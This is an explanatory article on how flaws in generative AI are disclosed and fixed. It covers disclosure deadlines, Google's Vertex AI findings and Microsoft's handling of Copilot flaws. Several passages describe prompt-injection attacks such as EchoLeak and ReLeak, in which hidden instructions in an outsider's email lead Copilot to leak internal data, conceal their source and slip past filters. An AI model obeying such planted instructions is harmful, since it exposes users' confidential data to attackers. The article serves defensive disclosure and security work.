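# Disclosing and Fixing Flaws in Generative AI: How Developers Practise It

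## How flaws are reported and fixed, and what generative AI changes

Most software contains mistakes that an attacker could exploit, and the people who find them often can't fix them. Disclosure means telling the people who can, and later telling users and the public. Software companies and security researchers have long-standing customs for this. Developers of generative AI (chatbots, coding agents and other systems built on models that have learned from large amounts of data to produce text, images or actions) adopted many of those customs. Not all of them fit, because trained models fail differently from ordinary program code and engineers fix them differently.

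### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security, for example by reading data they should not see. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately to whoever can fix it, allows time for a fix, and then makes it public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps handle such cases. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, everyone involved keeps asking what to do with what they know, and who else needs to know what, and when. The case is over when they have nothing more to do and nobody else needs to be told.

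Three roles matter most. The finder discovers the weakness and usually reports it. The vendor makes or maintains the product. The coordinator, such as CERT/CC, is a third party who helps when the vendor does not reply, when the finder and vendor disagree, or when the weakness affects many vendors. A fourth role, the deployer, has to install the fix. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

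A typical case starts with a private report, detailed enough for the vendor to reproduce the problem. The vendor's analysts then triage the report, checking that it is valid and ranking it against their other pending work. Engineers prepare a patch or, failing that, a workaround, and CERT/CC gives the reporter the job of confirming that it works. The parties then publish an advisory, often with a CVE, an identifier from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list that gives everyone the same name for the flaw. Users are not protected until deployers install the fix.

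People have long disagreed about how long the finder of a flaw should wait before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, grew out of dissatisfaction with letting the vendor decide. Its researchers had done that for over a decade, and Project Zero (2019) recounts that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore set a limit of 90 days, after which it would publish whether or not a fix existed. By July 2025 it had recorded 2,131 vulnerabilities under that limit and had published 95 of them with no patch available, so vendors had fixed about 95.5% in time. Ninety days became the usual limit. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* shortens the wait to seven days if attackers are already using the vulnerability against real people.

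The 90-day deadline is now getting shorter. From 2021 Project Zero had added up to 30 days after a fix so that users could install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November 2026 that the team was dropping the extra period and would publish at a flat 90 days, then at 60 from 2 February 2027 and at 30 from 3 January 2028. She argues that language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner and use a patch to identify the weakness it repairs almost at once. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, and will aim to call in a coordinator after 15 days without a reply. It still waits 30 days after a patch before giving full technical details,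 so the two organisations disagree about whether that pause protects anyone.

Shorter deadlines also have a drawback. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up", and cites a count by the firm VulnCheck of 100,000 vulnerabilities found in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Project Zero's older defence of publishing unfixed bugs also looks weaker now. The team argued that turning one of its reports into a working attack took so much skill that anyone capable of it could have found another way in, but language models make that skill easier to come by. Vendors raised a similar concern with the team, which is why the limit comes down in stages.

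All these deadlines concern reports that researchers send to a vendor. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Anthropic's new limits do not generally apply to bugs that outsiders report to Anthropic.

### Vulnerability, flaw and incident

PandasAI lets people query their data in ordinary language. In February 2025, CERT/CC listed a weakness in it that let an attacker run arbitrary code through the tool's prompt. Although PandasAI is an AI product, this is an ordinary software vulnerability, and the usual procedure for reporting and fixing flaws suits it well.

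A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. It is harder to classify because nobody has to break into a server or read anyone's files, and the model may do only what its software allows, yet the developer's rules on safe use have still failed. The broader term "flaw" means any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety, security or usage policy. It covers every vulnerability, as well as jailbreaks that are not vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same sense.

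Practice is less tidy than the definitions. After two jailbreaks that worked on a number of AI services turned up in April 2025, the coordinator CERT/CC published them as a "Vulnerability Note" titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). Four years earlier, slides from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), had discussed what would follow if machine learning flaws received their own CVE identifiers.

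An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has occurred. If a thief used the PandasAI weakness to copy a clinic's patient records, the copying would be the incident and the weakness would be its cause. When nobody has used a flaw, the people who need to know about it are mainly those who can fix it and those who run the product. After an incident like this one, the patients also need to know, even if the clinic repaired the tool the same afternoon.

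### What generative AI changes

Many ordinary bugs appear every time someone repeats the steps that trigger them. A language model's output usually depends partly on chance, so the same attack may fail nine times and work on the tenth. A developer may therefore be unable to reproduce a flaw that someone has reported honestly.

Suppose an attack succeeds in 10% of tries. The chance that one try fails is 0.9, the chance that 20 in a row all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and so the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

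1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, or about 88%.

This assumes that the tries are independent and that each has the same 10% chance of success, which may not be true of real tries. The 10% could be an average over many wordings of the attack, one in ten of which always works while the others never do. Someone who picks a wording at random and repeats it 20 times then has only a 10% chance of succeeding. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than 88%, and one whose account the developer suspends after the third failure will do worse.

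The same calculation applies to the developer's own tests. If a change leaves a flaw's success rate at 10%, engineers who then run the attack 20 times still have about a one in eight chance of seeing no successes. They need 29 tries to bring that chance below 5%, or 299 if the flaw succeeds in 1% of tries. A fix that cuts the rate from 10% to 1% still leaves an attacker with an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and an 87% chance in 200. A flaw described as fixed has often only become rarer, and readers can judge how much rarer only if the developer gives the success rate and the number of tries.

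On a phone or laptop, as Willis (2025) wrote for Project Zero, a vulnerability is fixed only when the user downloads and installs the update. Many generative models are hosted, meaning that they run on the developer's own servers. The developer is then both vendor and deployer, and can quickly change the model for all users. This is a large advantage because no user is left on the old version, and attackers have no patch to reverse-engineer.

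But users may not notice the change, and outsiders cannot inspect it. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero has always found it hard to decide whether a bug counts as fixed, particularly in code that is neither public nor shipped to users. Under the new policy, the publication date no longer depends on that decision. Fixes are even harder to confirm in a hosted model because its output is partly random. If a researcher's attack stops working, the cause may be a fix, a new model version, a filter that happens to catch their wording, or chance. Developers, in turn, can struggle to tell which system a report concerns. They told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how it was accessed (through the website, the programming interface or another company's product), but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

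A fix to a model can also be lost when the model is retrained or replaced. In program code, a fix is a changed line that stays changed until somebody edits it. If a developer instead trains a model to refuse an attack, the fix lies in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The next round of training alters those numbers for unrelated reasons, and a successor model may not start from the same weights. The refusal may well survive, but developers have to test for it to know. A separate filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs stays in place when the model changes, but its developers tuned it with the old model's behaviour in mind.

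Fixes can also block legitimate requests. A security engineer who asks how an attack works in order to block it may use nearly the same words as an attacker, so a model trained to refuse the attacker will refuse the engineer too. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program that adjusts Claude's safeguards for security professionals so that they can do defensive work, which suggests that the standard safeguards can't reliably tell the two groups apart. A test of a fix therefore needs to measure both how often the attack still succeeds and how often the changed system refuses harmless requests.

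One flaw may affect models from several developers, as the two jailbreaks of April 2025 did. Ordinary software products can also share a flaw when they contain the same faulty component, but their vendors can look up who uses that component. Competing chatbots can share a weakness without sharing any code. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, and they suspect commercial rivalry is the reason. The finder therefore has to write to every developer separately, and if the first developer to fix its model publishes the flaw immediately, attackers can try it on the others. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a disclosure procedure for AI flaws, and FLARE-AI would send one report to many developers.

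### From a finding to a lasting fix

In a feedback loop, a finding goes to the team that builds the system, the system is changed, and the change is tested. The loop has five steps.

1. **Find.** Someone inside or outside the company shows that the flaw exists, and records the model version, the route of access and how many tries it took.
2. **Route to an owner.** The finding goes to a team with the power to change the faulty part. In an AI product that could be the people who train the model, the people who run the filters, or the product team that decides which tools and data the model may use. A good report can die here if each of them takes it for another team's problem.
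3. **Change.** The owner retrains the model, adjusts a filter, removes a permission or redesigns the feature.
4. **Retest.** Someone runs the attack again, often enough for the result to mean something, along with variations on it and a set of harmless requests.
5. **Keep the test.** The team adds the attack to the checks that it runs on every later version. Without this step a retrained model can bring the flaw back and nobody will notice until the next outsider does.

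At the third step, a developer can block the particular input used in an attack or remove the weakness that made the attack possible. The same distinction applies to ordinary software. Project Zero reports several cases where a vendor's first patch was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability, and its researchers often press for deeper changes, such as exposing less code to attackers or eliminating a whole class of bug.

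In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads turn it against its user's intent. Suppose an assistant can read and send email, and a hidden instruction in one message gets it to forward private files to a stranger. The developer can train the model to ignore that instruction, but the next attacker will phrase it differently, perhaps in another language, or put it in an attachment. The developer can instead require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address. The model can still be fooled, but it can no longer leak the files this way. Requiring approval makes the assistant less convenient, which is one reason developers do not always do it. With a jailbreak, the text itself may be the harmful thing, so there may be no permission to remove, and the developer can only make successful attacks rarer.

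Rerunning the original attack can show that the patch works, but to show that the weakness is gone, testers have to try attacks that the engineers had not seen when they made the change.

### Accountable disclosure

A company can find and fix a flaw without anyone outside knowing it existed. The abstract of *Coordinated Disclosure for ML*, a 2024 RSAC conference talk, makes this point about red teaming (attacking a system, with permission, to find its flaws), calling it "a validation step, not an accountability mechanism."

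Accountable disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw and those it affects, then publishing what happened and what changed in a form others can check. This is a working definition, not an established standard. It requires more than coordinated vulnerability disclosure, since a vendor can follow that procedure and still publish an advisory with no evidence that the fix works. The definition leads to five questions, which apply to each case below.

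1. **Who was told?** The answer should cover the team that could make the repair, the users or companies affected, and other developers whose models may share the flaw.
2. **When?** There may be several dates. Since July 2025 Project Zero has made public within about a week that it has reported a vulnerability, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline, as Willis describes, and it holds back the technical details until later. An early warning need not give attackers much help.
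3. **What was published?** This can be anything from one line in a list of updates to the full report. Google is moving towards full reports: under the policy in Google's *Expanding Transparency*, it will automatically publish those submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn a reward of $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix and with some exceptions, such as special events involving unreleased products.
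4. **What changed?** The developer may have blocked one input, retrained the model, or taken away the permission that made the attack worth trying.
5. **Who checked?** The developer may have tested its own repair, or the finder or some other outsider may have done so. For a hosted model this is usually the hardest of the five to answer, because an outsider can test the new behaviour but has to take the developer's word for what lies behind it.

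## Google's Vertex AI research: publishing flaws found in-house

A company that finds a flaw in its own product can choose whether to disclose it, because no outside researcher is waiting to publish. In October 2024, Google published an account of flaws that one of its teams had found in Vertex AI, its platform for building and tuning AI models. Google's cloud security chief called on other AI developers to do the same.

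### What the team found

Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's chief information security officer, outlined the research in his office's newsletter, *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Venables, 2024). Google assigned its Cloud Vulnerability Research (CVR) team to Vertex AI before launching the Gemini models in 2023. The team found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the platform and fixed them. It then extended the research to another large cloud provider, found similar vulnerabilities in that provider's tuning architecture, and reported them through the provider's standard process.

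Tuning means training a ready-made model further on a customer's data, such as an insurer's policy wordings. The service is hard to secure because the provider has to run a job the customer designed on the provider's machines, and give that job access to stored data and models, while keeping the customer away from other customers' data and models.

Venables does not name the other provider or give the type of weakness or the dates of the fixes. He refers readers to the team's own post on Bug Hunters, Google's site for security researchers, for the detailed findings and some of the changes to the platform's architecture. His dates show that at least nine months passed between the team's assignment and his newsletter of 15 October 2024, but he does not say how much of that time the repairs took.

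He writes of hardening the platform's structure, which suggests that Google removed weaknesses rather than only blocking particular attacks. Since the flaws were in the platform and not in a model's weights, retraining Gemini should not bring them back, though new platform features could.

An in-house finding also has a more direct route to the people who can fix the flaw, and Venables credits the CVR team with the repairs as well as the discoveries. Mulholland (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, describes how this usually works at Google Cloud, where he directed security engineering. Security engineers sit with the product teams and go through likely threats with them while a product is still being designed. Google's researchers also combine several weaknesses into one attack to show where the architecture needs to change. Outsiders' reports lead to action less often. In the first year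 of Google's bounties for generative AI, about one in six of more than 140 reports led a product team to act, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, though that may reflect the quality of the reports as much as the route they took.

Venables mentions no outside test of the repairs, but outsiders continued to test the platform. A month after his newsletter, Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, published two more vulnerabilities in Vertex AI, which Google fixed. One let customers use a custom job to gain permissions they should not have had. As The Hacker News (2024) explains, Google ran such jobs under a service account that could list other accounts, manage storage and read database tables. The other vulnerability involved deploying a poisoned model.

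It is unclear whether either was related to what the CVR team had found. In January 2026, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) described two more ways, in other parts of Vertex AI, that default settings let a user with few privileges take over the more powerful accounts that Google's services use. Two outside investigations 14 months apart had now found overpowered service accounts, so whatever Google had hardened by 2024, it had not fixed all of this part of the design.

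### The case for publishing

Venables's main argument is based on the discovery on the other cloud. Providers build similar systems, so a flaw in one platform may well exist in another. If the company that finds it first fixes only its own platform and keeps quiet, the other platforms stay vulnerable until their owners or attackers find the flaw. If the company publishes after the repair, the other owners know what to look for.

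Venables also argues that stigmatising the discovery of vulnerabilities only helps attackers. His reasoning seems to be that if customers and competitors treat a published flaw as proof of carelessness, companies will hide their flaws while attackers keep looking for them. He wants developers to deal with security problems "without fear of reprisal".

The main argument for publication depends on flaws recurring across providers. The CVR team's work is thin evidence of this, because the team describes finding them at only one other provider. That provider learned of its flaws from a private report, so the episode mostly shows the value of testing a competitor's platform and reporting flaws to its owner privately. Publication matters for everyone the team did not test, such as smaller clouds and companies that run their own tuning systems, because Google can't test them all and may not know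 who they are.

Two flaws in Google's Vertex AI later gave better evidence that mistakes recur. On 20 February 2026 Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) announced a vulnerability in Vertex AI Experiments. The software kept files in storage areas with predictable names, so an attacker could claim a name before the customer did, and then steal or poison models. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a similar flaw in the code that developers use to upload models to Vertex AI. That code also relied on a predictable name and failed to check who owned the storage area. Google finished fixing it in April 2026. A mistake that can appear in two parts of one company's platform can easily appear in another company's platform. It is not clear whether the February bulletin helped anybody find the second flaw.

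### What attackers learn

Attackers also learn where to look when a company publishes a flaw. The CVR team had reported its findings to the other provider by the time it published, but Venables does not say whether that provider had finished its repairs. Any company that the team had not contacted learned of the flaws on the same day as the attackers. Mechler and Lister (2026), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, warn that the time defenders have to deal with a vulnerability before somebody exploits it is shrinking fast.

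Hosting makes this a little less serious because attackers have no patch to study. They have only Google's description, and Google decides how detailed it is and when to publish it.

But customers run some parts of an AI platform themselves, including the upload code that Unit 42 examined. An attacker could exploit that code without access to the victim's account. The Hacker News told developers to update to version 1.148.0 or later. Unit 42 had seen no attacks, but a full description of the weakness is now public, and anyone who has not updated is still exposed.

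A vendor can disclose a flaw without publishing every detail. In a few lines, Google's February bulletin gave the component, the affected versions, the kind of weakness and the possible harm. Engineers at another provider could use this information to check their own storage names, but a capable attacker could also use it, so a short notice reduces the risk without removing it.

None of this is a good reason never to publish. A company that never publishes leaves its competitors exposed to anyone who finds the same flaw independently, and such discoveries are becoming more likely if Silvanovich is right that language models help attackers find the same bugs sooner. The objection is a much better reason to warn other providers first and hold back the technical details for a while.

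### What the vendor leaves out

A vendor that publishes flaws in its own products also chooses which ones to publish. Venables writes that Google found vulnerabilities before anyone else, fixed them, and then found them at a competitor, an account that is very flattering to Google's security team. He does not say how many flaws the team found, so readers can't tell what share of them Google published.

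Researchers have long suspected the big cloud companies of silent patching, which means fixing flaws without disclosing them. TechTarget describes their complaints, including those of Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security firm Tenable. In June 2022 he accused Microsoft of playing down critical flaws in its Azure cloud and patching them silently, and he later made a similar accusation about another Microsoft product.

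Vendors have less choice about whether to disclose flaws that outsiders find, because the outsiders can publish them themselves. Microsoft's *Mitigating SSRF Vulnerabilities Impacting Azure Machine Learning* (2024) concerns flaws in Microsoft's machine learning platform that the security firms Tenable and Wiz had discovered. Microsoft fixed them on 9 May 2024, looked for signs that anyone had exploited them, and reported finding none. If Microsoft had said nothing, either firm could have disclosed the flaws. A company faces no such pressure when only its own staff know about a flaw.

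A rule set in advance would give the vendor less room to choose which flaws to publish. Google's upcoming policy of automatically publishing reports that earn large bounties is such a rule, but in-house researchers presumably do not receive bounties. A vendor could also publish yearly counts of the serious flaws its own teams had found, fixed and made public, so that readers would know how many remained undisclosed.

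Google has sometimes published fuller records of problems it found itself. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), the company discovered on 23 September 2025 that Vertex AI had sent a limited number of responses to the wrong recipients. The fault affected certain models from other companies, but not Gemini. Google dated its fixes to 28 September, published the bulletin on 21 October and added a CVE the next day. Outsiders can therefore work out that the repair took five days and that the public waited another 23, which they cannot do from Venables's newsletter. However, Google had less freedom to stay silent than it had over the CVR team's findings, because this was already an incident in which customers' output had gone to strangers, and anyone affected might have complained in public.

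### OpenAI's rules for flaws in other people's software

When the CVR team wrote to the other cloud provider, it followed that provider's procedure. OpenAI has published its own procedure for reporting flaws to other organisations. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced it in June 2025, and the full text, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), is dated September. The policy is "outbound" because it covers vulnerabilities that OpenAI finds in other organisations' open-source and commercial software, whether through code review by its staff or AI systems or through using the product. It does not commit OpenAI to publishing flaws in ChatGPT or its own models, which is what Venables was asking AI developers to do.

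Before OpenAI sends a report, a security engineer checks that it is accurate and that the problem can be reproduced. If an engineer found the problem, a second engineer does this check. OpenAI then generally follows the recipient's own reporting procedure. It prefers to use a vendor's security email address or GitHub's private reporting channel, avoids public bug trackers and generally does not take part in bug bounties. Staff also check whether OpenAI itself uses the affected code.

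OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for publication. The company explained that it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might need closer collaboration and more time to fix properly. Project Zero and Anthropic later had much the same expectation but shortened their deadlines.

Which of them is right depends on why fixes are slow. A vendor that has the staff but puts off the work will probably move faster if it faces a publication date, which is why Project Zero introduced its limit. If the vendor has nobody to do the work, the flaw may just be published without a patch. OpenAI's approach gives an overwhelmed vendor time, but it can also let a vendor with enough staff keep delaying.

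OpenAI says it may publish a flaw without the vendor's consent when there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, when the vendor cannot be reached or is not acting with proper diligence, or when the law requires publication. It may also publish when it considers this essential to protect itself, its users, other people or the public interest, or when it and the vendor disagree about severity. It can inform government bodies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, instead of the public.

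These exceptions are so broad that a vendor can hardly predict when OpenAI will publish. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether, which leaves outsiders little to hold it to. Project Zero can report how often vendors met its deadline, but OpenAI sets no deadline, so it can have no such figure.

### Whether maintainers can keep up

OpenAI's forecast of more bugs came true within about a year, most visibly at Anthropic. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, its most capable family of models for cybersecurity. On 6 October 2026 the broadcaster CNA reported that these partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, or roughly 1,000 a day. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the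 vulnerabilities have so far been rated critical or high severity.

The partners' figure comes from a survey of a limited number of them. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate needs some caution because the partners with the most to report may have been the most willing to answer, and Anthropic has an interest in a large total.

CNA's report gives the number of vulnerabilities found but not the number fixed. The second number matters more, because attackers would have reason to steal a long list of unfixed vulnerabilities.

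The work of fixing these vulnerabilities probably falls very unevenly. Many of the partners were presumably examining software that they make or run themselves. In that case the same organisation finds and fixes the flaws, as Google did, and can decide how many engineers to assign. The 5,500 open-source vulnerabilities are fewer but may be harder to handle, because volunteers maintain many open-source projects in their spare time and may not have asked for a scan. Anthropic's scanning found more than twice as many vulnerabilities in about six months as Project Zero had recorded under its deadline by July 2025.

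Suppose a volunteer can spare five hours a week for security work, and each report takes her four hours to check, fix and release. She can handle five reports in 30 days, or 16 in 90. If a scan of her project produces 20 reports, she will miss both the 30-day and 90-day deadlines, even if she starts at once and no other reports arrive. With 300 reports, which is conceivable for large, old software, she would need more than four years.

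Finders can take on some of the maintainer's work. False reports also take up maintainers' time, so it helps that OpenAI requires an engineer to review every machine-found report before it goes out. At an hour each, one engineer would need about three working years to review 5,500 reports, and a large AI company can afford the wages. Attaching a tested patch to each report would save the maintainer more time. OpenAI expects AI systems to get better at writing reliable patches. Under a programme Anthropic announced in October, open-source maintainers can apply for access to Mythos and other Claude models with fewer safeguards. Somebody who knows the project still has to read each patch and check that it breaks nothing else.

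If Anthropic sends this volunteer more than five serious vulnerabilities at once after its 30-day limit takes effect, it will have to give her extra time, help with the repairs, or publish flaws she has not yet been able to fix.

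## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: a report from outside researchers

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the start-up Aim Security, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office software. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and chats they can access. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot might later follow them and disclose internal data to the sender. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and described it as a "zero-click" prompt injection, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything.

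### From January to June

For *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) interviewed Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer. His team had spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, and reported EchoLeak to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates vulnerability reports for all Microsoft products. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems related to the vulnerability in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Microsoft and Aim both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June.

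These accounts give only the months of the report and the final patch, so the repair took between 90 and 150 days. Publication came 131 to 161 days after the report. Microsoft at best just met the usual 90-day limit, and probably missed it by several weeks. Aim chose to wait for the full fix, but under Project Zero's rules it would have published between 1 April and 1 May, before Microsoft had dealt with the problems it found in May.

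Gruss called the delay "on the (very) high side". He said it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and teach them about the vulnerability because it was so new. The problems that surfaced in May then added more work.

EchoLeak's novelty is only a partial excuse for Microsoft. Willison (2025), a programmer who commented on Aim's findings the day they came out, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft had also prepared for such attacks. Aim's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), describes a filter meant to catch hidden instructions and several restrictions meant to keep data from leaving. EchoLeak seems to have been new in getting past all of them without any help from the victim. It also involved more than one Microsoft product, which may be why the right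 teams were hard to find.

Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected. Ravia writes that Aim knew of none either, and otherwise relies on Microsoft's assurance. Outsiders cannot check that assurance, because any evidence would be in records that Microsoft holds. An employee probably would not have noticed the attack, since it could make Copilot conceal which email had instructed it. Microsoft's statement to Goldman does not explain how the company reached its conclusion.

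According to Ravia, no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack, so organisations that used Copilot had very likely been at risk. They learned this only after the fix. An early notice without technical details, of the kind Project Zero now publishes, would have let a cautious law firm stop using Copilot for a few months. Attackers would also have learned that a flaw existed, but they would still have had to do most of Aim's three months of work.

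### A CVE with nothing to install

EchoLeak received the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score comes from an industry-wide formula, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the inputs. An attacker could work remotely, without an account or any action by the victim, and could expose a great deal of confidential data. The inputs also included a low risk of altered data and no risk of an outage.

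INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in a Spanish public database, classifies the flaw as command injection. The category comes from ordinary software, where it means that a program runs an attacker's text as a command. Programmers can often fix such a bug by neutralising the special characters that separate commands from data. A language model has no equivalent characters, because any sentence in an email could serve as an instruction. The category describes the harm fairly well but suggests a cleaner fix than Microsoft could make.

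A few years earlier, this flaw might have had no CVE. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) recounts that cloud companies used to say nothing about vulnerabilities they had fixed on their own servers unless customers had to act. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities even when customers had nothing to install. The CVE programme had just changed its rules to encourage this, and they now recommend a CVE if a vulnerability could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud made the same commitment later that year. Both companies tag these entries "exclusively-hosted-service", and Microsoft lets customers filter them out.

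The security blog avleonov asked what use such a CVE is when the vendor has already fixed the flaw for everyone. Microsoft's advisory on EchoLeak, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives transparency as its only purpose. Customers can still make some use of the CVE. A company that learns its assistant could have leaked internal email may give the assistant access to fewer files, or ask Microsoft whether anyone accessed its data. Over several years, buyers can also use CVEs to see how often a product has had serious flaws, rather than rely on whatever researchers choose to publish.

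GCVE's copy of Microsoft's EchoLeak record has a dash where the affected version should be. A hosted product may have no version number that means anything to customers, but Microsoft could have given dates. Customers who want to search their own logs need to know when the exposure began and ended. Google has done better on the end date for a flaw in its Integration Connectors, which vuln.today lists as affecting everything deployed before the server-side patch of 11 December 2025.

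### How Microsoft rates AI flaws

EchoLeak fitted into Microsoft's existing procedure because the company already had a way to rate it. Microsoft (2023) had added AI flaws to its severity ratings in August 2023 so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss them within a common framework. In the version current in June 2026, the severity of a prompt injection depends on what it lets an attacker do. Microsoft rates the flaw Critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click on something first.

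Microsoft does not count an injection without such a consequence as a vulnerability. Microsoft (2025) explains that text goes into a model's input in order to influence its output, so influence alone is not a security breach. A webpage that gets Copilot to write a misleadingly cheerful summary is a security matter only if data leaks or Copilot does something the user did not intend. Microsoft also does not count it as a vulnerability when someone extracts the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

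Microsoft handles reports of harmful content, such as hate speech or weapons information, separately. It decides only whether they are in scope for investigation and gives them no severity rating. A researcher can therefore look up roughly how seriously Microsoft will take a data leak, but not a jailbreak. Severity is harder to define for content because it depends largely on how detailed the answer is and whether the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

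The table is only a guide, even for data leaks. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that required one click. By the table, that should have made it Important, but Microsoft rated it Critical, according to The Next Web. Microsoft says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which may explain the difference.

### Stopping the injection or limiting the damage

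When EchoLeak became public, Microsoft told Goldman that it was adding more layers of defence. It described its approach in a July 2025 post. The post doesn't mention EchoLeak and gives introduction dates for few of the measures, so readers can't tell how many were a response to Aim's report.

The post divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to succeed. One example is Spotlighting, which marks or transforms outside text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from the user's instructions. Another is Prompt Shields, a classifier that Microsoft trains on known attacks and keeps updating. (Developers can also train the model itself to resist injections, as OpenAI does for its ChatGPT Atlas browser.) A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, whatever the model does. For instance, Copilot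 can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it.

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences but writes that nobody yet has one for detecting injections. It calls the risk "inherent" in how language models work, and tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm. Customers can restrict which files Copilot may use, and Microsoft blocks known routes for leaking data. Microsoft also says that when someone reports a flaw, it protects against the whole class of flaws, including variants. For example, it says that after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a data leak, it blocked several related routes as well.

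Gruss thought a lasting repair would take more than this. He told Goldman that an AI agent handles trusted and untrusted text in the same "thought process", and compared it to a person who does everything he reads. He saw a choice between ad hoc controls and a new design that separates instructions from data more clearly. Microsoft has researched such designs. Its FIDES system uses information-flow control, an established technique in which software tracks where data came from and restricts what it may affect. The July post presents this research as groundwork for future defences.

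A year later, Microsoft added another probabilistic filter. According to Microsoft (2026), Defender for Office 365 began in early July 2026 to detect emails that try to manipulate AI assistants, and to quarantine those it flags with the highest confidence. It does so by default, but only for customers on certain plans.

### Later flaws of the same kind

In January 2026 Varonis disclosed Reprompt, which affected the consumer version of Copilot and needed one click. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) traces it to the same weakness as other attacks on language models, which cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from text that arrives with a request. SearchLeak followed in June. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes it as a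 combination of prompt injection and web security flaws. Varonis also found CoSnitch, another one-click attack. Microsoft fixed all three.

Microsoft assigned CVEs unevenly. Reprompt had none when iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* reported the fix. CoSnitch received one, with a score of 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft had promised CVEs only for critical cloud flaws, so it did not break that promise with Reprompt, but a count of Copilot's CVEs will miss some of its flaws. Other CVE entries are hard to classify. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24307 (GCVE-0-2026-24307)* (2026) records a Copilot flaw that scored 9.3, as EchoLeak did, and lists "improper validation" of input as the cause, but does not specify whether prompt injection was involved.

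The researchers who found EchoLeak moved to Cato Networks when it bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 they published ReLeak, three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that are the closest match to EchoLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an email from outside the organization could again get Copilot to send out internal data, and that Microsoft's filter for hidden instructions failed to stop it. Cato knew of no affected customers.

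Microsoft's repairs after EchoLeak made a difference. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* credits the company with limiting what the user's browser may load, though Ravia's account shows that some such limits already existed in 2025. The ReLeak researchers bypassed these limits by sending the data out through other Microsoft services. One of their three attacks used Copilot's tool for running code. Microsoft's documentation stated that this tool could not send data to the internet, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, but the researchers showed that it could. Microsoft was right to prefer deterministic defences, but these guarantee protection only if they are well engineered.

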